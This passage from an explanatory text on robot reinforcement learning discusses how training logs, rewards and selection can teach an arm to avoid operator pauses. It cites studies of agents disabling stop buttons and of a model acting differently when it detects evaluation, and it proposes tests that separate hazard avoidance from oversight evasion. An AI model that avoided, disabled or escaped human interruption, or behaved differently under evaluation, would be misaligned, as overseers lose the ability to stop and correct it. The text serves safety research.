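| Q-learning | Best action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Executed action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None; compares total rewards | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. Each either took modifications of its actions into account or ignored them, regardless of whether a supervisor or the whisky caused them. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch was less stable than it appears in the table, since individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that experiment.

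The designer can supply the missing distinction by choosing which action to record. Suppose the log records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it. Q-learning would then treat the random movements as part of the environment, where choosing "right" after drinking often moves the agent left. It would learn that drinking has bad consequences and avoid the bottle. Langlois and Everitt present this as an argument, not an experimental result. They add that it works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current situation. It would not work for the supervisor who simulated the agent's behaviour in other situations.

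### A rule for the log

A force limit should affect learning as the whisky ought to, and a pause button as the off switch ought to. For a trainer, this suggests a simple rule:

- For a protective stop, record the commanded action.
- For an operator stop, record the executed action.

To test the rule, suppose a stop freezes the workbench arm for 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Continuing is again worth 100 points. The arm earns nothing during the freeze and then carries on as before, so at the start of the freeze its future is worth

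0.99⁵⁰ × 100 = 60.5

Suppose advancing quickly at a certain spot leads to such a freeze on one visit in five. If the log records the command, Q-learning treats the freeze as a consequence of advancing, and the value of advancing falls to 0.2 × 60.5 + 0.8 × 100 = 92.1. If the log instead records what the arm did during the freeze, which was to hold still, advancing keeps its value of 100. Holding still for a step is worth 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, because the best next action is still to advance. The step that led to this spot also keeps its target of 100.

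Whether this is what the trainer wants depends on the stop. Suppose an alternative movement is worth 95 points:

| Cause of the freeze | Alternative worth 95 | Log records the command (92.1) | Log records the executed action (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit | Advance slowly | The arm slows down, as intended | The arm keeps hitting the limit |
| Operator's pause | Go behind the fixture | The arm moves out of reach | The arm stays within reach, as intended |

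The rule works only with some learning algorithms. Under ordinary Sarsa, a visit that ends in a pause gives the preceding step a target of 1 + 0.99 × 60.5 = 60.9, even if the log correctly records that the arm held still. Many robot-learning algorithms also add up the actual rewards over several steps before they bootstrap. Proximal Policy Optimization, the method in most of Pardo and colleagues' experiments, averages over many such sums. If a freeze occurs during those steps, its zero rewards lower the target whatever action the log records. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

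With these algorithms, it is better to end the recording when the operator presses pause, mark the end as a truncation and start a new recording when the arm resumes, so that they never receive the steps from the pause.

Cutting also helps if the robot can perceive the pause, for instance from a light on its wrist. The arm only holds still while the light is on, so the value estimates for all other actions in that situation are untested, and a neural network extrapolates them. If these estimates are low, the low value spreads back to the steps before the pause, and the arm learns to avoid the operator even though the log follows the rule.

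### Stops that are hard to label

The rule doesn't fully fit separation stops, because the person approaching may be coming to correct the arm. Recording the command would teach the arm to avoid places where people approach it. The trainer can instead record the executed action and deduct points for moving fast near a person. The arm then has an incentive to slow down, and it loses no points for staying near the person if it moves slowly, although it still loses some time.

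Labels can also be wrong, for instance when a log records only the name of the safety function and so lists the release of an enabling switch as a protective stop. If the operator pauses the robot on one visit in five and the log mislabels one in ten of these stops, the value of advancing within the operator's reach falls by 0.2 × 0.1 × 39.5 ≈ 0.8 points. This small drop is enough to make a detour worth 99.5 points the more attractive option.

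The opposite error, logging a force-limit stop as an operator stop, is more dangerous because the arm doesn't learn that its movement caused the contact. When the cause of a stop is uncertain, the trainer can truncate the recording and base any penalty on the measured force. The arm then still learns from a hard contact and isn't penalised for a pause without contact.

### The way back to work

The robot can also lose time after a pause ends. If the operator guides the arm 40 centimetres to one side and lets go, the arm first has to return to the housing. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, studied this in a grid world. In each 1,000-step trial, an agent earned 10 points for every step in a goal cell and lost 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a red button, which let the person move the agent away from the goal. The agent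 could disable the button by going to the button's cell.

Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points. When the interruptions began only after training, it earned 5,655 and never disabled the button, because it had not learned that this would help. When they occurred during training, it learned to disable the button and earned 9,945.

This seems to contradict the proof, since the agent used Q-learning. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm treated the forced movement as a result of the agent's own actions. If the agent chooses to stay in the goal cell but is moved three cells away, staying looks worse, just as it would if the commanded action were recorded.

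Riedl and Harrison propose connecting the agent to a simulation while the button is pressed. The real robot stops or follows the operator, while the agent receives simulated sensor readings and keeps collecting reward. When the operator releases the button, a copy of the policy that no longer learns steers the real robot back to work. The original agent takes over once the robot reaches a place with the highest reward observed so far.

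With this procedure, the agent earned 9,967 points, including simulated reward, and left the button alone. The real agent spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back. When the original agent took over as soon as the button was released, its return fell to 9,758, but it still didn't disable the button. In a slightly different layout, where steps outside the goal carried no penalty, it disabled the button every time. The full procedure prevented this. The few steps on the way back can therefore be enough to make an agent disable a stop button.

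A real workbench would need a simulation that the robot couldn't distinguish from reality, which is much harder to build than a simulated grid. Riedl and Harrison also don't prove that their method always works. But a trainer can use part of the idea without a simulation by starting the new recording only when the arm is back where the operator paused it. In any case, the last record before the pause and the first one after it must not form a single step. Otherwise the algorithm learns from a step in which the arm's last action appears to have moved it 40 centimetres to the side.

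### Deleting too much

Discarding every attempt in which the operator intervened distorts the data if the operator's decision to intervene depends on how the attempt turned out. In the earlier example of careless insertion, 10 of every 100 parts go in crooked, and the operator pauses the arm for 9 of those 10. Deleting those 9 attempts leaves 91, only one of which has a crooked part. The robot then learns that careless insertion fails in 1.1 per cent of attempts instead of 10 per cent.

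El Mhamdi and colleagues describe how, if someone interrupts a robot only when it reaches a certain situation and the trainer deletes every step that leads there, the robot learns as if that situation didn't exist. They prove that deleting interrupted steps is harmless if, given the situation and the action, the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on what happens next. An operator who pauses the robot in response to a crooked part violates this condition. The trainer should therefore keep everything up to the pause, including the measurement of the part, and delete only the steps recorded while the robot is paused.

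Interruptions change which situations the robot encounters most often, and El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a deep network may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push the robot into. They suggest training more often on steps recorded long after the last interruption, but they did not test this. Their proofs, like those of Orseau and Armstrong and of Langlois and Everitt, apply to tables that store a separate value for each situation and action. When a network updates its estimate for one situation, its estimates for similar situations change too, so a correct log makes avoidance less likely but does not rule it out.

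### When one robot's pause affects another

Robots that learn side by side can also learn from each other's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the car in front, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake. He still has full control of his car but can't use it safely, even when there is snow on the road.

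The problem would remain even if each car used a learning algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own. In a simple game, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses at random in 10 per cent of rounds. If the first agent chooses 0, it earns a point in 5 per cent of rounds. If an operator forces the second agent to choose 1 in 90 per cent of rounds, that falls to 0.5 per cent. The first agent can't see the cause, so it learns that 0 is a worse choice.

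El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every agent observes all the agents' executed actions and learns values for combinations of them. The computation this requires grows quickly with the number of robots. Agents that learn separately can instead receive a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them, and leave that step out of their training.

Suppose a second arm at the workbench fills the tray that the first arm takes parts from. When the operator pauses the second arm, the first runs out of parts and loses points. The trainer should mark the pause in both arms' logs. Otherwise the first arm may learn to avoid whatever usually precedes the second arm's pauses, such as the operator stepping up to the bench.

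### Choosing the best of many trained policies

A trainer can follow all these rules and still favour a robot that is hard to stop. Developers usually save many versions of a policy and deploy the one with the highest return. If some versions happen to avoid the operator and score better, this selection favours them even if no individual training run gave the robot an incentive to avoid the operator. The process resembles one round of an evolution strategy, which disabled the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's tests.

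At the workbench, a slow insertion within the operator's reach takes 5 seconds, and one behind the fixture takes 6. If the operator pauses the arm for a minute twice in every 100 insertions, the average time for an insertion within reach rises to 6.2 seconds. A developer who ranks the versions by parts per hour would then choose one that goes behind the fixture.

The developer can reduce this effect by leaving paused time out of the score, or by comparing versions in test runs without pauses. Crooked parts still have to count against a version, since otherwise the score would favour careless work. Recording how long the operator was able to reach the arm in each version also helps, because this may differ greatly between two versions with similar scores.

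### Learning from preferences instead of reward

*Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) uses no reward signal in this part of training, so the agent loses no reward when someone stops it. Before entering unfamiliar territory, the agent prompts a person to choose the better of two possible actions. It also records short clips of its behaviour, and the person chooses between pairs of them. Training adjusts the policy to predict these choices.

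They tested the method in a version of the Off-Switch world. In all 100 repetitions, the agent's preferred route after 50 questions avoided the button that disables interruptions. However, the questions were answered by a program that already had a safe policy and made no mistakes, so the result shows that the agent can learn from correct answers but not that people would give them.

Pressing a button that disables an off switch is easy to recognise in a clip, but the detour behind the fixture looks like an ordinary insertion. A person comparing two clips might prefer the detour because the arm stays clear of everybody's hands. They would have to know that the operator can't pause the arm there, and consider that important enough to choose the other clip.

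## Why identical actions leave the cause of avoidance open

A clip of the long route doesn't show why the arm takes it, and even a complete log of the arm's movements may not settle the question. The argument has three steps:

1. In training, the hazard and the operator's reach occur together. On the short route, the arm may hit a hand and the operator can pause it. Behind the fixture, neither can happen.
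2. A penalty for force stops and a penalty for operator stops therefore make the same actions best.
3. A log from these conditions fits both explanations equally well, however long it is.

### Two penalties, one route

A simplified workbench is enough to prove this. A finished part earns 10 points and each step costs 0.1. The short route takes 10 steps and the long one 20, so before any penalties they are worth

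short: 10 − 10 × 0.1 = 9

long: 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8

On the short route, a force stop and an operator stop each occur with probability 0.2. Assume for simplicity that a stop takes no time and the arm finishes the part afterwards. If the trainer deducts 10 points for one kind of stop and nothing for the other, the short route loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average.

| Stops that cost 10 points | Short route | Long route | Better route |
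|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | Short |
| Force stops only | 7 | 8 | Long |
| Operator stops only | 7 | 8 | Long |
| Both | 5 | 8 | Long |

Arms trained with the force penalty and arms trained with the operator penalty both end up taking the long route. Under either penalty, an arm loses 10 points on one short insertion in five, so on average its estimates also approach 7 and 8 at the same pace. If an arm stores only these two estimates, its memory is the same under either penalty, and the trainer couldn't inspect it to find out which penalty caused the avoidance.

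Bayes' rule shows what the log is worth as evidence:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the log if force stops are the cause ÷ probability of the log if operator stops are the cause)

The log is equally probable under either cause, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A trainer who starts out thinking that force stops are three times as likely as human oversight to be the cause will still think so after a million insertions. These odds can change only under conditions where the hazard is present without the operator's reach, or the reverse.

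### A habit that responds to neither

The arm may also take the long route regardless of what is on the short one. Perhaps it copied demonstrations by someone who preferred approaching from behind the fixture. This habit would produce the same log as either of the two penalties.

A robot can also keep a behavior it learned from a penalty after the penalty is gone. Suppose the arm learned the detour because of operator stops, but its only inputs are its joint angles and the position of the housing, so it cannot detect whether the operator is there. The stops explain why the arm learned the detour, but the finished policy would take it even in an empty room. A trainer who asks why the arm avoids the short route should therefore specify whether they are asking about the training or the finished policy, because the answers can differ.

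### The same loss of control in every case

Suppose the operator can press the pause button during all 10 steps of the short route, but during only 5 of the 20 steps of the long one. If the arm switches to the long route, the share of working time in which the operator can pause it falls from 100 to 25 per cent. The drop is the same even if the arm has never lost a point for an operator stop and takes the long route only to avoid hitting hands.

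Philosophers distinguish the intended effects of an action from its side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this distinction into a test for AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it when guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. For an arm that only avoids contact, leaving the operator's reach is the same kind of side effect, but the operator still cannot reach the arm, just as Alice still loses her car.

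The trainer therefore has to measure loss of oversight separately. Carey and Everitt's behavioural conditions suit this purpose because they don't depend on the system's intentions. Under these conditions, control depends on both the system and the particular person, so the measurement at the workbench should involve the people who will work there. A tall operator may be able to reach over the fixture when a shorter colleague can't.

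An arm that learned to avoid operator stops may also leave oversight intact. For example, if the factory later installs a pause control on the bench, the arm may keep taking its detour even though the operator can now pause it anywhere.

The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. If the arm avoids contact, padding and a lower speed near people could lead it to take the short route again. If it avoids the operator's pauses, these changes won't bring the arm back to that route, and adding a pause button behind the fixture might just lead it, after retraining, to move somewhere else out of the operator's reach.

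### Which goals fit a given behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. It adds that this is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, someone can predict parts per hour at an unchanged workbench without knowing why the arm takes the detour, but they need to know the reason if they plan to move the fixture.

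Some of the ambiguity never matters, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each step of a task that never ends, leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. They call the ambiguity experimental unidentifiability when two different reward functions both make the observed behaviour optimal in the environment at hand. The ambiguity between a force penalty and an operator penalty is of this second, more serious kind.

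It might seem that the arm gives more away if it doesn't always pick the better route. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for varied actions and so choose better actions more often, but not always. If the bonus has a weight of 0.5, the workbench arm takes the long route with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(8 − 7)/0.5)) = 0.88

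A trainer who knows the weight can calculate from the 88 per cent figure that the routes differ by one point, but either penalty produces that difference.

Cao and colleagues calculate how much of the reward function a policy leaves undetermined in general. With 100 situations and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities of the four actions add up to 1 in every situation, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free. This is why a 10-point penalty can be moved from force stops to operator stops without changing the policy. Only a single constant remains undetermined if the observer sees the agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough.

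*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour also does not determine the reward for combinations of situation and action that never occur. In training, the arm never meets a hand in a place where the operator can't pause the arm, so its log contains no evidence of what it would gain or lose there.

### Behaviour alone does not fix a goal

All these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it is after, or that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy:

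p(R) = policy

An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, since a planner may simply produce that policy whatever the reward. Three combinations that fit the workbench arm are:

- a planner that picks the best route, with a penalty for contact;
- a planner that picks the worst route, with every reward and penalty reversed, so that contact earns points;
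- a planner that picks the long route whatever the reward, with a reward of zero.

The last of these is the fixed habit. The second sounds absurd, but it would produce exactly the same movements as the first in any workplace. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore can't tell these two apart by watching the robot in more environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann study machines that infer what people want. Because people make systematic mistakes, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether somebody failed to get what they wanted or wanted something else. To decide between the two, the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that don't come from the observations.

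A robot's trainer can narrow down the causes of avoidance further than someone who sees only the robot's actions, because the trainer knows the learning algorithm and that it tends to raise the return. The trainer can therefore rule out a planner that picks the worst route, but not a habit, since a network that performed well in training may keep acting the same way after the reasons for doing so have gone. An assumption about the planner can also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far an agent may depart from the standard models before using those models leads to false conclusions about its reward.

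### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. In the two-route model, "the arm avoids collisions" and "the arm avoids being paused" are equally simple because each attaches one penalty to one event, even though only the second involves a person's decisions. The habit is simpler than both because it needs no penalty.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is general. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A planner that ignores the reward is among the simplest explanations for any behaviour, and reversing both the planner and the reward adds little to the program's length. This result holds for programming languages in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. It doesn't hold for every language, because somebody could design one in which the preferred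 explanation is a single character.

The objection is stronger if it concerns the learning algorithm instead of the observer, because networks do favour some explanations over others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The training did not determine whether colour or shape should matter. They then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Across 108 agents, the choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Shape generally counted for more than colour. When an agent had learned to find one object and then another, the first object's features still influenced its choices, and reversing the order could change its final preferences.

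The explanation these agents settled on depended on what stood out in the image and on what they had learned earlier. A workbench arm that loses points only for contact might learn to associate the loss with the operator's sleeve, because its camera shows the sleeve well before the wrist sensor registers any force. The arm would then avoid people, including those who can't pause it.

An appeal to simplicity succeeds if the trainer has evidence about which cues similar networks have picked up after similar training. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences fairly well from its training history, though only for small mazes and coloured shapes. The appeal also succeeds if the robot's policy receives no information about the operator, directly or indirectly, because the policy then can't respond to the operator's reach.

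### The designer knows the reward

The reward is written in the code, so a trainer doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. If the code deducts points only for force stops, it seems obvious that the arm avoids contact.

This is often right as an account of the training. The trainer has to check that operator stops didn't lower the return in some other way, for instance because the log recorded them as terminations or the arm lost time while it stood still. If they didn't, operator stops gave the arm no reason to prefer the detour. The training log may also help if the two kinds of stop occurred independently and the arm updated its estimates after each insertion, because the value of the short route should then have dropped after force stops and not after operator stops.

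But the code doesn't show what the finished policy responds to. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The mouse was always rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in most mazes the cheese lay in the top left corner. With ordinary training on a random mix of mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1 per cent of the mazes was enough for the mouse to learn to seek the cheese.

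Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they hardly change the average reward. If 1 insertion in 100 separates contact from the operator's reach, and taking the wrong route there lowers the reward by 1 point, an arm that follows the wrong cue loses an average of 0.01 points per insertion. Training may stop long before it corrects such a small loss.

Knowing the reward therefore identifies the cause of avoidance only if training included enough insertions in which following the wrong cue lowered the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that look for the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the corner task, these methods needed exceptions in only 1 per cent of mazes, and some needed fewer. If the exceptions never occurred, only a version that could create them by editing existing mazes could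 find them.

### More varied data

Varying the conditions helps only if it separates the possible causes. A thousand lighting conditions, part shapes and sleeve colours can't distinguish the two explanations if every place where the arm can hit a hand is also a place where the operator can pause it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) likewise argues that even unlimited feedback to an agent in one environment may not determine which reward applies in another. In its example of two small grids, only feedback from the first determines a reward that works in both.

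Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a small number of environments to remove all experimental ambiguity. But their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each one. A trained network may do badly in a new layout just because the layout is unfamiliar, and a trainer could mistake its errors for a preference.

Adding new conditions during training may prevent the arm from following the wrong cue, but it also changes the policy, so the trainer learns little from the retrained arm about why the old version took the detour. To find out which cue the old policy follows, the trainer can test it under new conditions without retraining it.

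Varied tests can also fail because the robot behaves differently in a test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on signs of being evaluated, good results in a finite set of tests only narrow its policy down to a group of policies that all behave well under those tests. To show that such systems exist, he trained a small language model that complied when a prompt openly announced an evaluation but not reliably when the prompt only implied one. A robot at a workbench could also behave differently in tests without any strategy. An arm might slow down for a person's hand but not for the grey plastic dummy used in tests, and the trainer would then learn little from the results about its behaviour with people.

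### Can a simple policy evade anyone?

Some readers will object to the word "evasion", because a small network that turns joint angles and camera images into motor speeds has no concept of an operator. The researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lander that avoided interventions by staying off the ground. This example seems to confirm the objection, since the simulation contained no person to evade.

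However, the definition of oversight evasion requires the robot's choice to depend on whether a person can or will intervene, without requiring the robot to have an idea of the operator. Ward and colleagues use a similar criterion for intention: if an agent changes its behaviour once an outcome is fixed in advance, it was acting to bring that outcome about. They apply this to two agents from earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, without needing a theory of what either agent believed. One agent had trained on levels in which the coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to collect the coin. The other agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

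They acknowledge that this criterion covers a very broad range of systems. The criterion matches the ordinary idea of acting for a reason only if the agent would do the best thing in every changed situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains from doing so. Few trained robots come close to meeting these conditions. Saying that a robot arm evades oversight is therefore a modest claim about what its choices depend on, and it doesn't imply fear, resentment or a plan.

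The sceptic is right that when an arm takes the long route in an empty room, its finished policy isn't evading anybody, even if the arm learned the detour from the operator's pauses. But many factories retrain their robots on new logs. If each retraining deducts points for pauses, the arm will shift to routes where the operator can't pause it, and moving the fixture will only change which routes those are. The training process then responds to the operator's ability to intervene, although no single version of the policy does.

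## Testing whether the robot avoids the hazard or the human

On the original workbench, a trainer can't tell from a log of the long route whether the arm avoids contact or the operator's pauses, because both always occurred on the same route. The trainer can separate them by changing one and leaving the other alone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such tests on simulated agents. One agent had learned to go to a yellow line in a maze. In test mazes with only red lines and yellow gems, it consistently went to the gems, so it had learned to follow the colour instead of the shape.

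At the workbench, the trainer varies two things independently: whether contact on the short route can trigger a force-limit stop, and whether the operator can pause the arm only on the short route or equally well on both routes.

### Four conditions

In the simplified workbench, the short route is worth 9 points and the long one 8 before any penalties. Each type of stop occurs on one in five insertions by the short route, so a 10-point penalty lowers the arm's score by 2 points on average. The test has to distinguish the contact-avoiding arm, which loses points only for force-limit stops, from the pause-avoiding arm, which loses points only for operator stops.

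The trainer removes the hazard by padding the arm and the side of the fixture that faces the operator, so that the force on even a trapped hand stays below the limit. The trainer equalises the operator's reach by adding a second pause control that works behind the fixture, and the operator uses it as often as the wrist button.

| Condition | Contact-avoiding arm (short against long) | Pause-avoiding arm (short against long) |
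|---|---|---|
| Original bench | 7 against 8: long | 7 against 8: long |
| Padding only | 9 against 8: short | 7 against 8: long |
| Second pause control only | 7 against 8: long | 7 against 6: short |
| Both changes | 9 against 8: short | 7 against 6: short |

Adding only the padding brings the contact-avoiding arm back to the short route, but not the pause-avoiding arm. Adding only the second pause control brings back just the pause-avoiding arm, because its detour no longer prevents any pauses. Both arms take the long route on the original bench and the short route after both changes, so those two conditions don't distinguish them.

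Each change has to be large enough to alter the arm's choice of route. If the padded arm still triggers a force stop on more than one short insertion in ten, the short route remains worth less than 8 points and the contact-avoiding arm keeps avoiding it. If the operator uses the second control on fewer than one long insertion in ten, the long route remains worth more than 7 points and the pause-avoiding arm keeps using it. Either arm would then take the long route in all four conditions, as an arm with a fixed habit would.

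### Habits and mixed motives

An arm may also avoid both contact and pauses. The same arithmetic gives a different pattern for each combination:

| What lowers the arm's return | Original bench | Padding only | Second pause control only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force stops, 10 points each | Long | Short | Long | Short |
| Operator stops, 10 points each | Long | Long | Short | Short |
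| Both, 10 points each | Long | Long | Long | Short |
| Both, 3 points each | Long | Short | Short | Short |
| Neither; the detour is a habit | Long | Long | Long | Long |

If the arm loses 10 points for each type of stop, either penalty alone is enough to keep it on the long route. The short route scores 7 against the long route's 8 with padding, and 5 against 6 with the second control. The arm returns to the short route only after both changes, when the scores are 7 and 6. If it loses 3 points for each type of stop, the average loss is 0.6 points per type, and the arm takes the long route only because the two losses together lower the short route's score to 7.8, just below the long route's 8. Either change is then enough to bring the arm back.

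A trainer who leaves out the condition with both changes can't tell whether the arm is responding to two strong penalties or following a habit. Real policies vary their route from one insertion to the next, so the trainer compares how often the arm takes each route.

### Why adding oversight is safer than removing it

The trainer could also disable the pause button, so that the operator can't pause the arm on either route. The predictions would be the same. The pause-avoiding arm would return to the short route, now worth 9 points against the long route's 8, and the contact-avoiding arm would stay on the long route.

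But if the arm avoids its operator, this test sends it through the area where it can hit people's hands, and nobody there can pause it. With a second pause control, the arm also returns to the short route, but the operator can pause it throughout the test. The factory can keep the control afterwards, which improves oversight whatever caused the detour.

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents software for testing robots and recommends a similar approach. Before the robot executes an action, a series of programs called guards can change it, or reject it and end the trial. Researchers can therefore allow the unsafe behaviour they want to study and block anything too dangerous. The paper cites an evaluation without such protection, in which a robot controlled by the language model GPT-6 Astra took several unsafe actions, which damaged hardware and eventually halted the tests.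 At the workbench, a guard could cap the arm's speed but should not change the route it chooses.

### The test, step by step

1. Save a copy of the policy, switch off learning, and list everything the policy observes.
2. Write down the predictions, the measures and the number of trials. Generate all starting positions in advance and use the same set in every condition, as *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) does when it compares robot policies.
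3. Put a dummy hand with a force sensor where the operator's hand would be. Limit the arm's speed and check that the emergency stop works on both routes.
4. Run the original condition and compare the results with the log of an ordinary shift. If the arm behaves differently, find out why before going on.
5. Run the four conditions in several short blocks and in random order, so that a worn gripper or a tired operator doesn't affect only one of them.
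6. Compare the arm's choice of route with the predictions, and measure separately how much control the operator had.
7. If the arm changes nothing, check that it could detect the changes before calling the detour a habit.
8. Retrain copies of the policy under changed stop rules to find out what the training process responds to.

### What a fixed policy can respond to

A policy that no longer learns can respond only to what it observes. If the second pause control is in the operator's pocket, where the arm's cameras can't see it, the arm will behave as before, even if it learned the detour from the operator's pauses.

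The values in the table are for an arm that has had the chance to learn what each observed change does. If the policy was fixed before the padding was added, a contact-avoiding arm may stay on the long route because it hasn't learned that the padding makes contact harmless.

For a fixed policy, the trainer therefore has to use cues that were already informative in training. If the arm's camera shows the operator's hands, the trainer can keep the dummy hand out of the short route while the operator stands close enough to press pause. The operator can equalise reach by standing at the end of the fixture, within reach of both routes. A policy that has learned to keep its wrist away from the operator can then detect that the detour no longer does this.

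### Retraining under changed stop rules

Retraining answers a different question, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues help to make precise in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone doesn't qualify, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues generally count a learning robot's training process as an agent, but not its finished policy.

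They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, and ice makes it slip to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90 per cent of rounds, so the mouse finds it with probability

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If somebody moves the cheese to the left in 90 per cent of rounds, a mouse that can learn from many rounds will start going left. If the change affects only one round, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse will still go right. Kenton and colleagues call the lasting change a mechanism intervention and the single-round change an object-level intervention.

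Padding the fixture for an afternoon while a fixed policy runs is an object-level intervention, which shows what this version of the arm responds to. In a mechanism intervention, the trainer retrains copies of the arm under each of the four conditions and sees which route they learn. If they learn the short route only when the operator can pause them on both routes, the training process has been favouring detours that prevent pauses, even if the fixed policy took its detour in every test.

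The trainer should retrain with the original algorithm and log settings, because algorithms differ in whether they take operator stops into account. The number of training runs matters more than the number of insertions, because five hundred insertions by one retrained arm are only one result of training. If all four runs under one condition learn the short route and all four under another learn the long one, such a split would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. With three runs per condition, the figure is 10 per cent.

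Retraining can also show why pauses lower the return when the code contains no penalty for them. Kenton and colleagues distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values only for its consequences. To tell which applies, an experimenter cuts off the consequences and sees whether the agent still adapts. At the workbench, the trainer can leave paused time out of both the log and the episode's time limit. If the retrained arms return to the short route, they had been avoiding the lost time. If they still take the detour to prevent pauses, the trainer should look for another reason that pauses lower the return, such as being logged as terminations.

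The trainer should finish testing the saved policy before drawing conclusions from retrained copies, because even a modest change in training can lead an arm to follow a different cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over just the rightmost 20 per cent of the levels.

### When the arm keeps taking the long route

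Psychologists face a similar problem when they test whether an animal acts from habit. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments, describes a common method in which a rat learns to run to food and experimenters then pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. They call the behaviour a habit if the rat still runs to the food afterwards, and goal-directed if it stops. Another method, contingency degradation, gives the animal the reward whatever it does. The second pause control works in much the same way, because the operator can then pause the arm whichever route it takes.

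An unchanged route is weak evidence of habit if the robot may not have registered the test. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed behaviour can look like a habit when experimenters don't devalue the outcome enough. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that a contingency test failed to detect habit formation in people.

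The trainer can check whether the arm responds to the changes at all, for example by slowing down or shifting its path when the operator moves to the end of the fixture. If its movements don't change, the camera may not show the operator there, or the policy may not use that part of the image.

Positive evidence of a habit is better still, but Turner and Balleine (2023) point out in *Stimulus control of habits* that psychologists have no established test that provides it. They argue that experimenters should also show that a particular stimulus triggers the response. In their experiment, rats learned a different response to each of two signals, both for the same reward. After the reward lost its value, the rats kept responding, and each signal still triggered its own response. The robot's trainer could similarly move the housing or cover the fixture to see which sight triggers the detour.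 If the detour follows the position of the housing regardless of hands, padding or the operator, a habit is a good explanation.

### Measuring control and contact

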